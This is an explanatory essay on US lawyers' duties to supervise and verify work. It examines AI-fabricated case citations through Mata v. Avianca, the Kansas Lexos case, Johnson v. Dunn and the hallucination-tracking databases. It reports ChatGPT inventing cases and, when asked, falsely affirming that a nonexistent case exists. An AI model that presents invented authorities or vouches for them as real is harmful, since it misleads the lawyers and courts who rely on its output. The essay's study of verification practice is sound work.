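# How professional duty-to-supervise rules shape human oversight of AI assistants

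## What a duty to supervise requires, and how invented cases reach courts

In the United States, a lawyer who runs a law firm or directs other people's legal work has a duty to supervise, which means making reasonable efforts to ensure that the people and tools they oversee meet the profession's standards. Separately, the lawyer who signs a court filing certifies it to the court, no matter who wrote it. Both obligations are decades older than generative AI.

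Since 2023, judges have had to apply duty-to-supervise rules to a new kind of mistake, in which filings cite cases that an AI system made up. The judges' orders and related guidance from bar associations (lawyers' professional bodies) form an unusually detailed public record of human-in-the-loop oversight, an arrangement in which a person must review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. The weakness of any such arrangement is that a person can approve the output without checking it. Rules differ in whether they get the reviewer to open the source and check it or only to sign, and that difference matters to anyone who has to oversee an AI assistant, in law or elsewhere.

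### How a brief is made

A brief is the written argument a lawyer files to persuade a judge. Someone researches the law for earlier decisions that help the client, and someone drafts an argument around them. Another lawyer, often a more senior one, reviews the draft. A lawyer signs it, and the firm files it through the court's electronic system, where the judge and the other side can read it. In a big firm a different person may do each step, while a lawyer practising alone does them all.

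American courts follow precedent, so much of a brief consists of showing that an earlier court decided a similar question the way the client wants. A citation shows where to find that decision. For example, "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" refers to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, and to a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Anyone with a legal database can look up a citation, and many cases are also on free websites, but busy readers don't check every one. Before AI, a properly formatted citation nearly always came from someone who had at least seen the case, so the format was decent evidence of the research.

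Language models break that link. A model like the one behind ChatGPT generates text a small piece at a time, and each piece is a likely continuation of what came before, based on patterns in its training text. Court opinions follow a regular format, so a model can produce the party names, volume number, court, year and a sober paragraph of reasoning for a case that doesn't exist, because the generating step doesn't include looking anything up. The risk is greater when a lawyer asks a leading question, such as a request for cases that support a weak argument, because the most natural continuation is a supportive case, whether or not a court ever decided one.

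For example, ChatGPT generated the address above for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a case that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel found that this address in the Federal Reporter belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, an unrelated decision by a different appeals court.

A fabricated authority is a cited case, statute or quotation that does not exist, such as *Varghese*. A misrepresented authority is a real source cited for something it does not say. The fake *Varghese* opinion itself contained both, since some of the cases it cited were invented and others had correct names and citations but did not address the point at issue. Many legal AI products now search real decisions, which should make fabrication rarer, but they can still cite a real case for a claim it doesn't support. Looking up the citation exposes a fabricated case, but somebody has to read the decision to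 catch a misrepresented one.

### The rules, one by one

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of lawyers, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The rules become binding only when a state adopts them, often with small changes. A lawyer who breaks the state's version risks discipline, which affects the licence to practise. Discipline is different from a sanction, which is a penalty that a court imposes within a particular case.

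Model Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to be competent, which means bringing to each matter the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation it reasonably needs. The ABA's commentary extends this duty to understanding the benefits and risks of relevant technology.

Model Rule 3.3 concerns candour towards the court. In the version on the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Candor Toward the Tribunal* (1985) page, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, or knowingly fail to correct a material one that the lawyer made earlier. A lawyer who cites a fake case without knowing it is fake has probably not broken this rule, but breaks it by failing to correct the citation after learning the truth.

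Model Rule 5.1 covers lawyers who supervise other lawyers. The Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers and Supervisory Lawyers* requires partners and others with comparable authority to make reasonable efforts to have firm-wide measures in place that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to see that the supervised lawyer follows them. Supervisors are personally responsible for another lawyer's violation only if they ordered the conduct, knowingly ratified it, or, in the wording that the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes, knew of it while there was still time to avoid or soften the consequences and failed to act. The Nebraska commentary treats partners, heads of company and government legal departments, and people in the middle of a firm's hierarchy as managers.

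Model Rule 5.3 applies the same structure to people who are not lawyers, such as paralegals, investigators and outside contractors. The profession's rules do not bind a paralegal, so the standard is a little different. Under the Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance*, the supervising lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations. The American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3* repeats the narrow test for when a lawyer is responsible for the nonlawyer's conduct. The drafters wrote the rule about a "person", but in 2012 the ABA changed the last word of the title from "Assistants" to "Assistance" to make clear that it also covers outside services, the category that AI tools fit most easily. The fit is still imperfect, because a tool cannot be disciplined or trained as a person can.

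Cognella's textbook chapter *A Lawyer’s Obligation to Supervise Their Subordinates* points out that the ABA has never defined how much supervisory effort is reasonable. The ABA instead recommends internal policies for spotting conflicts of interest, tracking deadlines and accounting for clients' money, among other things. These policies address classic law firm failures, and the list does not include checking that a cited case exists. Richmond (2012) writes in *Watching Over, Watching Out* that clients look to a firm's partners to set reasonable standards for the quality of its work.

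Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, by contrast, is a court rule that judges enforce directly in federal civil cases. By signing, filing, submitting or later arguing from a paper, a lawyer certifies that its legal contentions have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A party who appears without a lawyer certifies the same thing. If a lawyer breaks the rule, the firm shares responsibility except in exceptional circumstances. The penalty may be no harsher than deterrence requires. A lawyer does not break the rule merely by being wrong about the law or by arguing a theory that is unlikely to succeed.

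### Three duties that people confuse

These rules contain three separate duties: to do the work well, to supervise others, and to answer for what one signs. For example, the first could apply to a junior lawyer who pastes a fabricated case into a brief, the second to the partner who manages the junior, and the third to another lawyer who signs the brief.

The junior's failure is one of competence under Rule 1.1. The partner's compliance with Rule 5.1 depends on the partner's efforts and not directly on the result. A partner who trained the junior, set a sensible policy and checked on the work may have complied even though the invented case got through, while a partner who did none of that may be in breach even if no invented case ever turns up. Rule 11 requires the signer to make a reasonable inquiry, whatever the junior or the partner did. Lawyers call this duty nondelegable because it stays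 with the signer even when someone else does the work.

The three duties also apply at different times. A firm can set up its supervision months before a brief exists. The signer's duty applies at filing and again each time the lawyer relies on the same paper afterwards.

### What the ABA said about AI

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first full statement on generative AI. A formal opinion is the committee's interpretation of the Model Rules. State regulators give it weight but need not follow it. According to the legal-software vendor Vaquill, 30% of respondents to the ABA's 2024 technology survey reported using AI, and accuracy was their main concern.

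The committee created no new duties. According to the legal-technology blog LawSites, it said lawyers need not become AI experts but must reasonably understand what the tool they use can and cannot do, or get help from someone who does. They may not rely on or submit its output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". Before submitting anything to a court, they must review the output, including its analysis and citations, and correct misstatements of law and fact, misleading arguments and any failure to mention controlling authority.

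The committee applied the supervision rules, 5.1 and 5.3, to the people who use the tools. Managers should set clear policies, train staff in ethical use and monitor compliance. When a firm sends work to an outside provider, its lawyers must make sure that the provider also meets professional standards, including confidentiality.

How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. The committee gave the example of a tool built for legal practice, or one doing a discrete job such as generating ideas, which may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience with it gives a reasonable basis for trusting the results. This is sensible, since nobody needs to verify a brainstorm as they would a brief. But the wording could cause two problems. The phrase "verification or review" treats the two activities as interchangeable, when they can differ completely in what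 they catch. And good past experience is a shaky reason to check less when errors are rare and look just like correct output, because a lawyer who never opened the sources can't know whether the earlier results were right.

The committee expected that it and its state counterparts would publish updates as the tools developed, but the ABA appears not to have revised or supplemented the opinion since. Vaquill still listed the July 2024 text as the official one on 11 October 2026. *Client insists on lying in loan application?* (Hudson, 2026) described a more recent ABA ethics opinion in November, but that opinion deals with clients who plan a fraud. A New York City Bar Association committee has called for a national AI framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

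The newer guidance has come from the states. The Alabama State Bar relied on Opinion 512 in its own formal opinion and likewise concluded that AI puts existing obligations in a new setting without creating new ones, for solo lawyers and large firms alike. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its governing body approved on 31 October, include a separate guideline on diligence and verifying AI-assisted work. A proposed advisory opinion in Florida covers AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only drafting text. Under the proposal, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything that requires a lawyer's own judgment, as Robert (2026) reported on 3 December in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*.

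### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case came a year before the ABA's opinion. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. His lawyer was Steven Schwartz of Levidow, Levidow & Oberman. Avianca moved the case from state to federal court, where Schwartz was not admitted to practise, so his colleague Peter LoDuca put his own name on the case. Schwartz continued to do all the substantive work.

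In January 2023 Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability for international flights. Schwartz wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He had only ever practised in state court, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. So he tried ChatGPT, which he took to be "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue his side, then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, all of which it generated. He confirmed two of the cases in the firm's database. For the fake ones he had only the excerpts ChatGPT gave him, and he quoted from those.

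LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March, under penalty of perjury. He testified that he read it "basically looking for a flow" and checking for large grammatical errors. He did not open any of the cases, and there was no evidence that he asked Schwartz how he did the research. The two had been colleagues for more than 25 years, and LoDuca assumed the work was reliable.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers looked up the citations, which neither man had done properly. They told the court that they could not find most of them, and listed seven by name. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. In April the judge, P. Kevin Castel, who had searched and could not find them either, ordered LoDuca to produce copies of the decisions. LoDuca got extra time by falsely stating that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. He then signed an affidavit that Schwartz had written,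 with more ChatGPT text attached as the "decisions". The affidavit did not mention that Schwartz had by then searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, and nobody admitted the truth until 25 May.

On 22 June Castel imposed a single penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, LoDuca and the firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. He wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. The lawyers failed in the gatekeeping role that existing rules already assigned to them.

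This case does not show that every unchecked citation earns a fine. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March or April. Because he raised Rule 11 on his own initiative, binding precedent required him to find subjective bad faith, a demanding standard, so much of the opinion is about lies and evasions after the filing. If Avianca had asked for sanctions instead, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the filing, but after that an objectively unreasonable statement would have been enough to sanction them.

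Castel did, however, find separately that LoDuca had acted in bad faith when he signed in March, because he had made no inquiry at all. An inadequate inquiry, Castel reasoned, might have been merely unreasonable. LoDuca also knew how little Schwartz knew about federal law and how limited the firm's research tools were, which counted further against him.

LoDuca therefore paid as the signer, and any duty he had to supervise others under Rule 5.1 played no part in the penalty. The firm paid because Rule 11 made it share responsibility for its lawyers, and the court did not find that its policies were bad. Courts have since received many more filings with invented cases, some with several signers. Some courts now also require a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular check took place.

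### Verification and the rubber stamp

LoDuca did review the document in the ordinary sense of the word, so "review" is too loose a term to be much use here. Verification means comparing a statement with its source in a way that would reveal any error. Rubber-stamp review means approving a document without such a check, whether or not the reviewer read it.

A reviewer far more conscientious than LoDuca might spend two hours on a brief, reading every word, fixing the grammar, reordering the argument and striking out a paragraph that doesn't follow. That checks the logic and the prose, but if she opens no source, she still won't know whether the cited cases exist, because a fabricated citation looks just like a real one. Whether a review counts as verification depends on which error one is worried about, not on how much effort the reviewer makes. Castel's treatment of LoDuca fits this. He knew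 that LoDuca had read the filing for style, and he still described what LoDuca had done about the law as no inquiry.

A good lawyer can sometimes recognize a fake case by reading it, but I would not want a court's accuracy to depend on that. The *Varghese* excerpt that LoDuca submitted in April began as a claim over one man's death and turned into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and thought that reading the opening passages would have been enough to expose it. The March brief, however, contained only short quotations, which gave a reader much less to judge, and a model that writes better will leave fewer clues of this kind.

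A better objection is that lawyers could not work without relying on colleagues. Castel considered an earlier case, *Braun*, in which a judge declined to sanction a junior lawyer who had signed a complaint containing a false statement. That lawyer had relied on the client's signed verification, a partner's dealings with the client and the firm's files, and had no reason to suspect any of them. So a signer who opens no source may sometimes escape punishment, and may even have acted reasonably, for instance if a competent colleague has already pulled every case. In that situation the colleague did the checking. The signature added nothing to it, and would have looked the same if the colleague had not checked.

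Schwartz's own attempts at checking clarify the definition. At one point he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and the chatbot generated a reply that it "does indeed exist". This resembled a check, but the answer came from the same process that had produced the error, so it could not be relied on to reveal it. His search for the full decision was a real comparison with the source, and it exposed the fake because he found nothing. He explained the result away, recalling that he thought "Maybe it's unpublished" and "Maybe it was appealed."

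## Reading the record of sanctioned filings

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, had collected 2,334 decisions from around the world about filings like the one in *Mata* by 23 November 2026. The decisions are good evidence of how checks fail, because judges question the people involved and write down the answers, but they are poor evidence of how often checks fail or which lawyers fail most.

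### What counts as a case

Charlotin started his AI Hallucination Cases database in April 2025, when he realized how little data there was on the subject. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags them. His coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there.

A decision qualifies for Charlotin's database if the court discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the AI use, which he calls "a judgment call on my part". He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court, so the database leaves out filings whose false citations nobody noticed, filings that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote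 about them, and AI-assisted filings with accurate citations.

Many of the filings in the record were never sanctioned. In May 2026, a federal judge in California imposed no penalty on a lawyer who had cited three cases fabricated by ChatGPT. The software vendor Vaquill AI (2026) downloaded the data on 12 October and counted 587 American entries involving lawyers. Of these, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money, while others ended in a warning or an order to explain.

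The use of AI is often inferred. For 321 of those 587 entries, the database lists the tool as "Implied", and for another 145 as "Unidentified". An invented case is a strong sign of AI, but lawyers cited real cases for the wrong point long before chatbots existed, so some entries of that kind may be human error. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) has looser criteria and includes suspected and disputed incidents. Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI.

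Other lists of American cases give different totals. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared three lists in early June. Charlotin's had 1,058 cases, while the two big commercial research services, Lexis and Westlaw, had attached warnings to 889 and 797 decisions. The federal counts were fairly close, at about 720, 673 and 645. The state counts were about 340, 216 and 152, so the largest was more than double the smallest. The record is therefore least reliable for state courts, which hear most American lawsuits.

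### A count that may have started to fall

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them written that year. The total reached 1,522 at the end of May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 were American. The database grew by about five entries a day up to 10 October, then by between three and four a day until 23 November.

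Robert also gives quarterly figures for 2026: 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. Decisions can take months to reach the database, so the apparent decline may not be real. These figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. The database held about 712 at the end of December 2025, so about 230 older decisions must have been added since then, an increase of about a third.

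The newest decisions are the most likely to be missing, so the figures for the last two quarters will probably rise. The fourth-quarter figure also covers only a little more than half the quarter. At the same pace, the full quarter would total about 200, still far below the third quarter's 376, so some of the decline is probably real, though it is too early to say how much.

Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doubts that the problem was ever very big, "all things considered". Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave a more pessimistic account in June in *Who Checks the Citations?*. They combined Charlotin's list with their own research, found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and reported that the number was growing every year. They also found no consistent improvement in citation accuracy across ChatGPT models released up to late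 2025. Their data end before the decline begins, so both accounts could be right for the periods they cover.

### Who appears in the record

Self-represented litigants, who appear in court without a lawyer, outnumber lawyers in the record. They accounted for 885 of the American entries in Vaquill AI's October count, compared with 587 for lawyers. Lee classifies 64% of 100 British entries as involving self-represented litigants, 18% as involving lawyers, and the rest as mixed or unclear. The record also includes judges, and *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites a tracker that had linked 16 of them to fabricated citations by April 2026.

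*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) provides the closest look at the lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, downloaded Charlotin's American entries on 9 October 2025, kept those involving lawyers or paralegals, and removed three that did not belong, leaving 114 cases going back to *Mata*. Pfefferkorn read the orders to see whose filing was at fault, then looked up each firm's size, usually on its website. This took some guesswork, for example when a lawyer had no website and practised under a name like "Law Office of Jane Smith".

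The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices, because some involved several firms. Half of the 129 (65) were solo practices and another 51 had between 2 and 25 lawyers, so 90% had 25 lawyers or fewer. Only 11 firms were larger, including two with more than 1,000 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defence in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcies and family cases. Only 34 cases identified the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

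A year later there were five times as many lawyer entries, but ChatGPT's share had hardly changed. Vaquill AI found a named tool in 117 of the 587 entries. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold specifically to lawyers. ChatGPT is not necessarily more error-prone than its rivals, because a very popular tool would appear often even if it were no worse. The firm sizes are harder to update because the database does not record them, so someone would have to repeat Pfefferkorn's searches by hand.

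### Do small firms check less?

Whether the 90% figure reflects badly on small firms depends on their share of all AI-assisted filings by lawyers. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as "dominated by small and solo practices" but gives no percentage. If firms with up to 25 lawyers produce 90% of these filings, small and large firms appear in the record equally often per filing. If small firms produce only 75%, they appear three times as often per filing as large firms.

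Even a threefold difference would not prove that small firms are more careless, because their opponents may be better at catching them. A solo lawyer who sues an airline or an insurer will often face a defence firm with paid databases and staff to look up every citation, which is how Avianca's lawyers found the fake cases in *Mata*. When two solo lawyers face each other, perhaps neither checks the other's citations. Better detection could also explain part of the plaintiffs' 56%. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and limited support in small offices, which could plausibly cause a real difference, but the 114 cases can't separate the two explanations.

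A solo lawyer may have an assistant to supervise but has no partner to review the draft. If solo practices still make up half of the lawyer entries, in about four out of five American entries the filer had no colleague who could have checked the citations. Most of the record therefore concerns people who failed to check their own work. Only a minority of cases involve one lawyer relying on another, as LoDuca relied on Schwartz, and these bear most directly on supervision.

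### From reported cases to a failure rate

The number of cases reported in a year equals the number of AI-assisted filings, times the share that contained a false citation, times the share of those that someone caught and a court wrote up. Charlotin's count gives only the product, and all three factors have probably changed since 2023.

Both AI use and self-representation in court have grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that self-represented litigants' share of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year.

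Nobody has a reliable figure for how many filings involve AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022. To calibrate their method, they used filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI writing. This is a clever way to handle the lack of labelled data, but it could miss the lawyers who edit and check most carefully, because their filings look least like those in the database. The researchers also showed that one commercial-style detector could flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

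Shah and Levy estimated that AI-generated text made up 1% of self-represented litigants' federal filings in 2023 and 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark behind Shah and Levy's detection software did not include legal text, and that such software tends to flag writing by non-native English speakers.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from the legal-software company Clio, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. This understates the rate because the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI and many in which nobody filed a brief, while the 955 exclude errors that went unnoticed.

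Detection has also changed. Charlotin began maintaining his list only in April 2025. Outside contributors now send him cases, the commercial services label them, and a federal appeals court has quoted his figures in an opinion. Judges who know about *Mata* have more reason to check citations they would once have trusted. Many older errors probably went unnoticed. Liu and colleagues ran an automated checker on state supreme court briefs filed before language models were in use and found several citation errors. They also mention a 2009 federal case in which the court discussed a made-up citation.

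The table below shows how misleading the count can be. Every input is hypothetical.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Share with a false citation | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Filings with a false citation | 2,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Share caught and written up | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| Reported cases | 100 | 300 | 180 |

From the first year to the second, reported cases triple even though the failure rate halves, and courts receive 1,000 more bad filings than before. In the third year, reported cases fall by 40% while the failure rate rises by half. This could happen if AI tools stopped inventing cases and began misdescribing real ones, since misdescriptions are harder to catch. It could also happen if judges got tired of writing about bad filings.

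Even the true failure rate would not show how much lawyers check. A false citation reaches a court only if the AI tool produces it and nobody removes it before filing. If tools made half as many errors and lawyers checked as much as before, the failure rate would halve. So if Charlotin is right that better technology explains most of the decline in 2026, the decline is no evidence that rules or penalties have made lawyers more careful.

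### What data would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would come from a random sample of briefs in public court files. Researchers could verify every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. If 1% of briefs contained a fabricated authority, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 of them, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. Briefs from before 2022 would provide a baseline. Recording each firm's size would help answer the question left open by Pfefferkorn's 90% figure, though comparing small groups of firms would take a much larger sample.

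Court files contain only the errors that remained at filing, so researchers would also need the drafts to measure how well lawyers check AI output. A firm that kept each AI-generated draft could compare it with the filed version and count the false citations its lawyers had removed.

Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis and runs an AI company, makes a more modest proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026). He asks Congress to require the federal courts' administrative office to publish statistics on AI-related sanctions and fee awards, as it already must for certain sanctions against debtors' lawyers in bankruptcy cases. Congress would amend 28 U.S.C. § 476, which already requires the office to publish reports on judicial activity, and judges would still decide whom to punish.

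An official count would be more complete than one that depends on volunteers and searches, and it would show whether sanctions cluster in particular courts or kinds of case. It would not cover state courts, mere warnings, errors that nobody caught, or filings without errors. Roberts also hopes the data would show whether judges' orders requiring lawyers to disclose AI use deter fake citations. That would be hard to tell from sanctions alone, because a judge who issues such an order will probably also look harder for invented cases, so sanctions could rise even as lawyers became more careful.

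## Deciding who must check the work

A minority of recorded cases involve several lawyers, and in these, more than one person had both the chance and the duty to catch the error. In two of them, one in Kansas and one in Alabama, the judge made every lawyer explain what they had done, so the false citations can be traced from one lawyer to the next.

### Five signatures in Kansas

Lexos Media sued the retailer Overstock for infringing its patents on changing the image of a computer cursor. In June 2025 Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had relied on an incomplete definition of "cursor image", and to rule in its favour without a trial. Lexos's lawyers had until 7 July to answer. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Kansas determined from the lawyers' sworn statements how they had divided the work of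 answering.

Sandeep Seth, who had practised for more than 30 years, took responsibility for drafting, reviewing, finalizing and filing both responses. On 28 June he wrote a first draft of the brief defending the expert and used ChatGPT to find cases for it. For the second draft he told ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's request, with supporting case law. He checked none of the results and told nobody where they came from. His mother and aunt were dying at the time. He said he had meant to check the citations but either thought he already had or forgot in his distress.

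Three of the other lawyers worked at the Texas firm Buether Joe & Counselors. Michael Doell, an associate (a junior lawyer), read Seth's draft, added exhibit numbers and suggested fixes for small typos. Kenneth Kula, a senior colleague, was handling a different motion and was on holiday abroad when the briefs were filed. Christopher Joe, who managed the firm and led the case, never looked at them. The fifth lawyer, David Cooper, was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the court's district who files alongside lawyers from elsewhere. He received the drafts on the day they were due, read them in full, saw nothing suspicious and filed them.

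Judge Julie Robinson listed eleven problems in the expert brief. One was a fabricated authority, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, whose case number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson had handled. Most of the others involved real decisions with invented quotations or meanings. For example, Seth's brief attributed to *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* a quotation that a court should not exclude an expert simply for misreading a patent term. The quotation does not exist, and the appeals court in that case approved the exclusion of expert evidence partly because the expert had misread a patent term.

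| Lawyer | Role | Read the expert brief? | Checked its citations? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seth | Wrote it, with ChatGPT | Yes | No | $5,000 and removal from the case |
| Joe | Lead lawyer, head of his firm | No | No | $3,000 |
| Kula | Senior lawyer on another motion | No | No | $3,000 |
| Cooper | Local counsel, filed it | Yes | No | $1,000 |
| Doell | Associate, made small edits | Yes | No | None |

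Robinson publicly admonished all five. She also ordered Seth to report himself to his licensing authorities, and ordered Seth and Joe to file descriptions of new procedures for keeping their citations accurate.

All five broke Rule 11 because each signed and none made a reasonable inquiry into the law. In *Mata*, Castel had to find bad faith because he had raised the issue himself. Robinson also raised it herself, but the appeals court that covers Kansas applies an objective test, so it did not matter that four of the five knew nothing about ChatGPT. Joe and Kula pointed out that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect Seth of using it. Robinson answered that "they did not have to sign the documents". Cooper had less choice, since lawyers from outside the district cannot file there without local counsel. But the court's rules required him to take a meaningful part in the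 case, and he had already found and corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier draft.

Doell was the hardest case. Robinson found that his superiors had put him in an "untenable position". They had asked him to tidy up the work of a far more experienced lawyer, and nobody expected him to question its substance. One superior was abroad and the other took no part. She still held that he had breached Rule 11, because he signed without making a reasonable inquiry, which would have exposed the errors. At the rule's second stage, where the judge weighs each lawyer's relative fault, she decided that the public admonishment was enough.

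The fines depended on more than how much each lawyer checked. Cooper paid $2,000 less than Joe or Kula. He had at least read the briefs, but he had verified no more than they had. Robinson gave heavy weight to Cooper's remorse and his acceptance that checking was his duty, whereas Joe and Kula accepted no responsibility. Cooper had also volunteered to stop acting as local counsel for out-of-state lawyers for a year.

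### A partner's additions in Alabama

In Kansas the false citations came from the main author, but in *Johnson v. Dunn*, which the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama decided in 2025, they came from a reviewer. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, had sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. In May 2025 Dunn's lawyers at Butler Snow filed one motion for permission to question Johnson under oath and another for an order making him answer written questions and hand over documents.

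William Cranford wrote the first drafts of both motions and sent them to his supervisors. He was "of counsel", a title for a lawyer who is neither a partner nor an associate, so he ranked below the partners but was not a beginner. Matthew Reeves, a partner and the group's deputy leader, added four citations to the first motion and one to the second, which he returned at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. All five citations came from ChatGPT and were false, and Reeves verified none of them.

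Cranford read the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both motions. He told the court he did not normally check citations his supervisors added. William Lunsford, the group's leader, did not read the first motion. He scanned the second on Sunday evening, looking mostly at the facts and the bold headings, and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. He said he would have reviewed it in more detail if he had been the only reviewer.

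This reflected an unwritten convention in the group that whoever adds an authority makes sure it is accurate. The convention divides the work efficiently, and it seems to have worked well before. Butler Snow later hired another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in the team's earlier filings, and that firm found no other fabricated or misrepresented authority. But if the person who added a citation skipped the check, nobody else would do it. Lunsford said that in more than a decade he had never known Reeves to add a citation without validating it, but Judge Anna Manasco noted that Lunsford described no way he would have found out.

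Two other lawyers' names appeared under the motions. Daniel Chism, an associate, had received the drafts by email but had not worked on them. Lynette Potter had no part in the case, and Cranford had put her name on the second motion by mistake. Manasco sanctioned neither of them. In Kansas, Joe paid $3,000 over a brief he had never opened, but he led that case and had allowed his name to go on the filing, whereas nothing suggested that Chism had authorized anyone to sign for him.

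### Why the usual rules did not apply

Cranford, Reeves and Lunsford all admitted what had happened, yet Manasco had trouble finding a rule that they had broken. Both of the Butler Snow motions concerned discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side obtains evidence from the other, and Rule 11 has excluded motions made under the discovery rules since 1993. The committee that wrote the exclusion expected two of those rules, 26(g) and 37, to cover misconduct in discovery. According to Richmond (2025), Rule 26(g) applies to a lawyer who improperly certifies a discovery request, response or objection, and Rule 37 applies to certain abuses of the discovery process. As Manasco read them, neither lets a judge punish false statements of law in a motion. She called this an apparently unintended anomaly, and wrote that in any other kind of motion Cranford's conduct would have been "a textbook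 Rule 11 violation".

Rule 3.3, the duty of candour, was no easier to apply, because it covers only knowing falsehoods and none of the three lawyers had looked up the citations. A lawyer who cites a case after searching for it and failing to find it breaks the rule, but may avoid breaking it by never looking. Alabama's highest court had not said whether the rule covers unverified AI output, and Manasco declined to extend it that far.

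That left her with inherent power, a court's authority to discipline the lawyers who appear before it even when no written rule covers their conduct. To use it she had to find bad faith or something equivalent; ordinary recklessness was not enough. She found it for all three lawyers. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings, including his own firm's policy. Cranford had twice made no effort to check, when even a spot check would have exposed the problem. Lunsford had neither checked the motion to compel nor asked anyone else to, and he tried to get out of the hearing when she ordered the lawyers to explain themselves.

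Manasco decided that a fine would be too mild and instead publicly reprimanded the three, removed them from the case and referred them to their licensing bodies. These penalties were harsher than anything Cooper or Kula faced for much the same omission, but they had a weaker legal basis. Robinson needed to find only that signing without checking was unreasonable. Manasco had no power to punish ordinary carelessness, and another judge might have found nothing worse than that.

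### How colleagues come to rely on each other

Cranford trusted Reeves because Reeves was his boss. Doell had a similar reason not to check Seth's work. A junior lawyer who looks up a partner's citation may seem to doubt the partner and will nearly always find the citation correct, so checking is a little awkward every time and rarely useful.

Co-authors of equal rank can also wrongly assume that someone else has checked the work. Cooper told the Kansas court that he had relied on Seth and Doell for the accuracy of the citations. But Doell had worked only on exhibit numbers and typing errors in the expert brief, so he had never taken on the job of checking citations. Robinson's account does not suggest that Cooper asked either man what he had checked. Firms can make the same mistake. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer used AI tools to generate an outline containing false citations, and colleagues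 at two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, worked it into a brief. Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases* that nobody verified the contents before filing.

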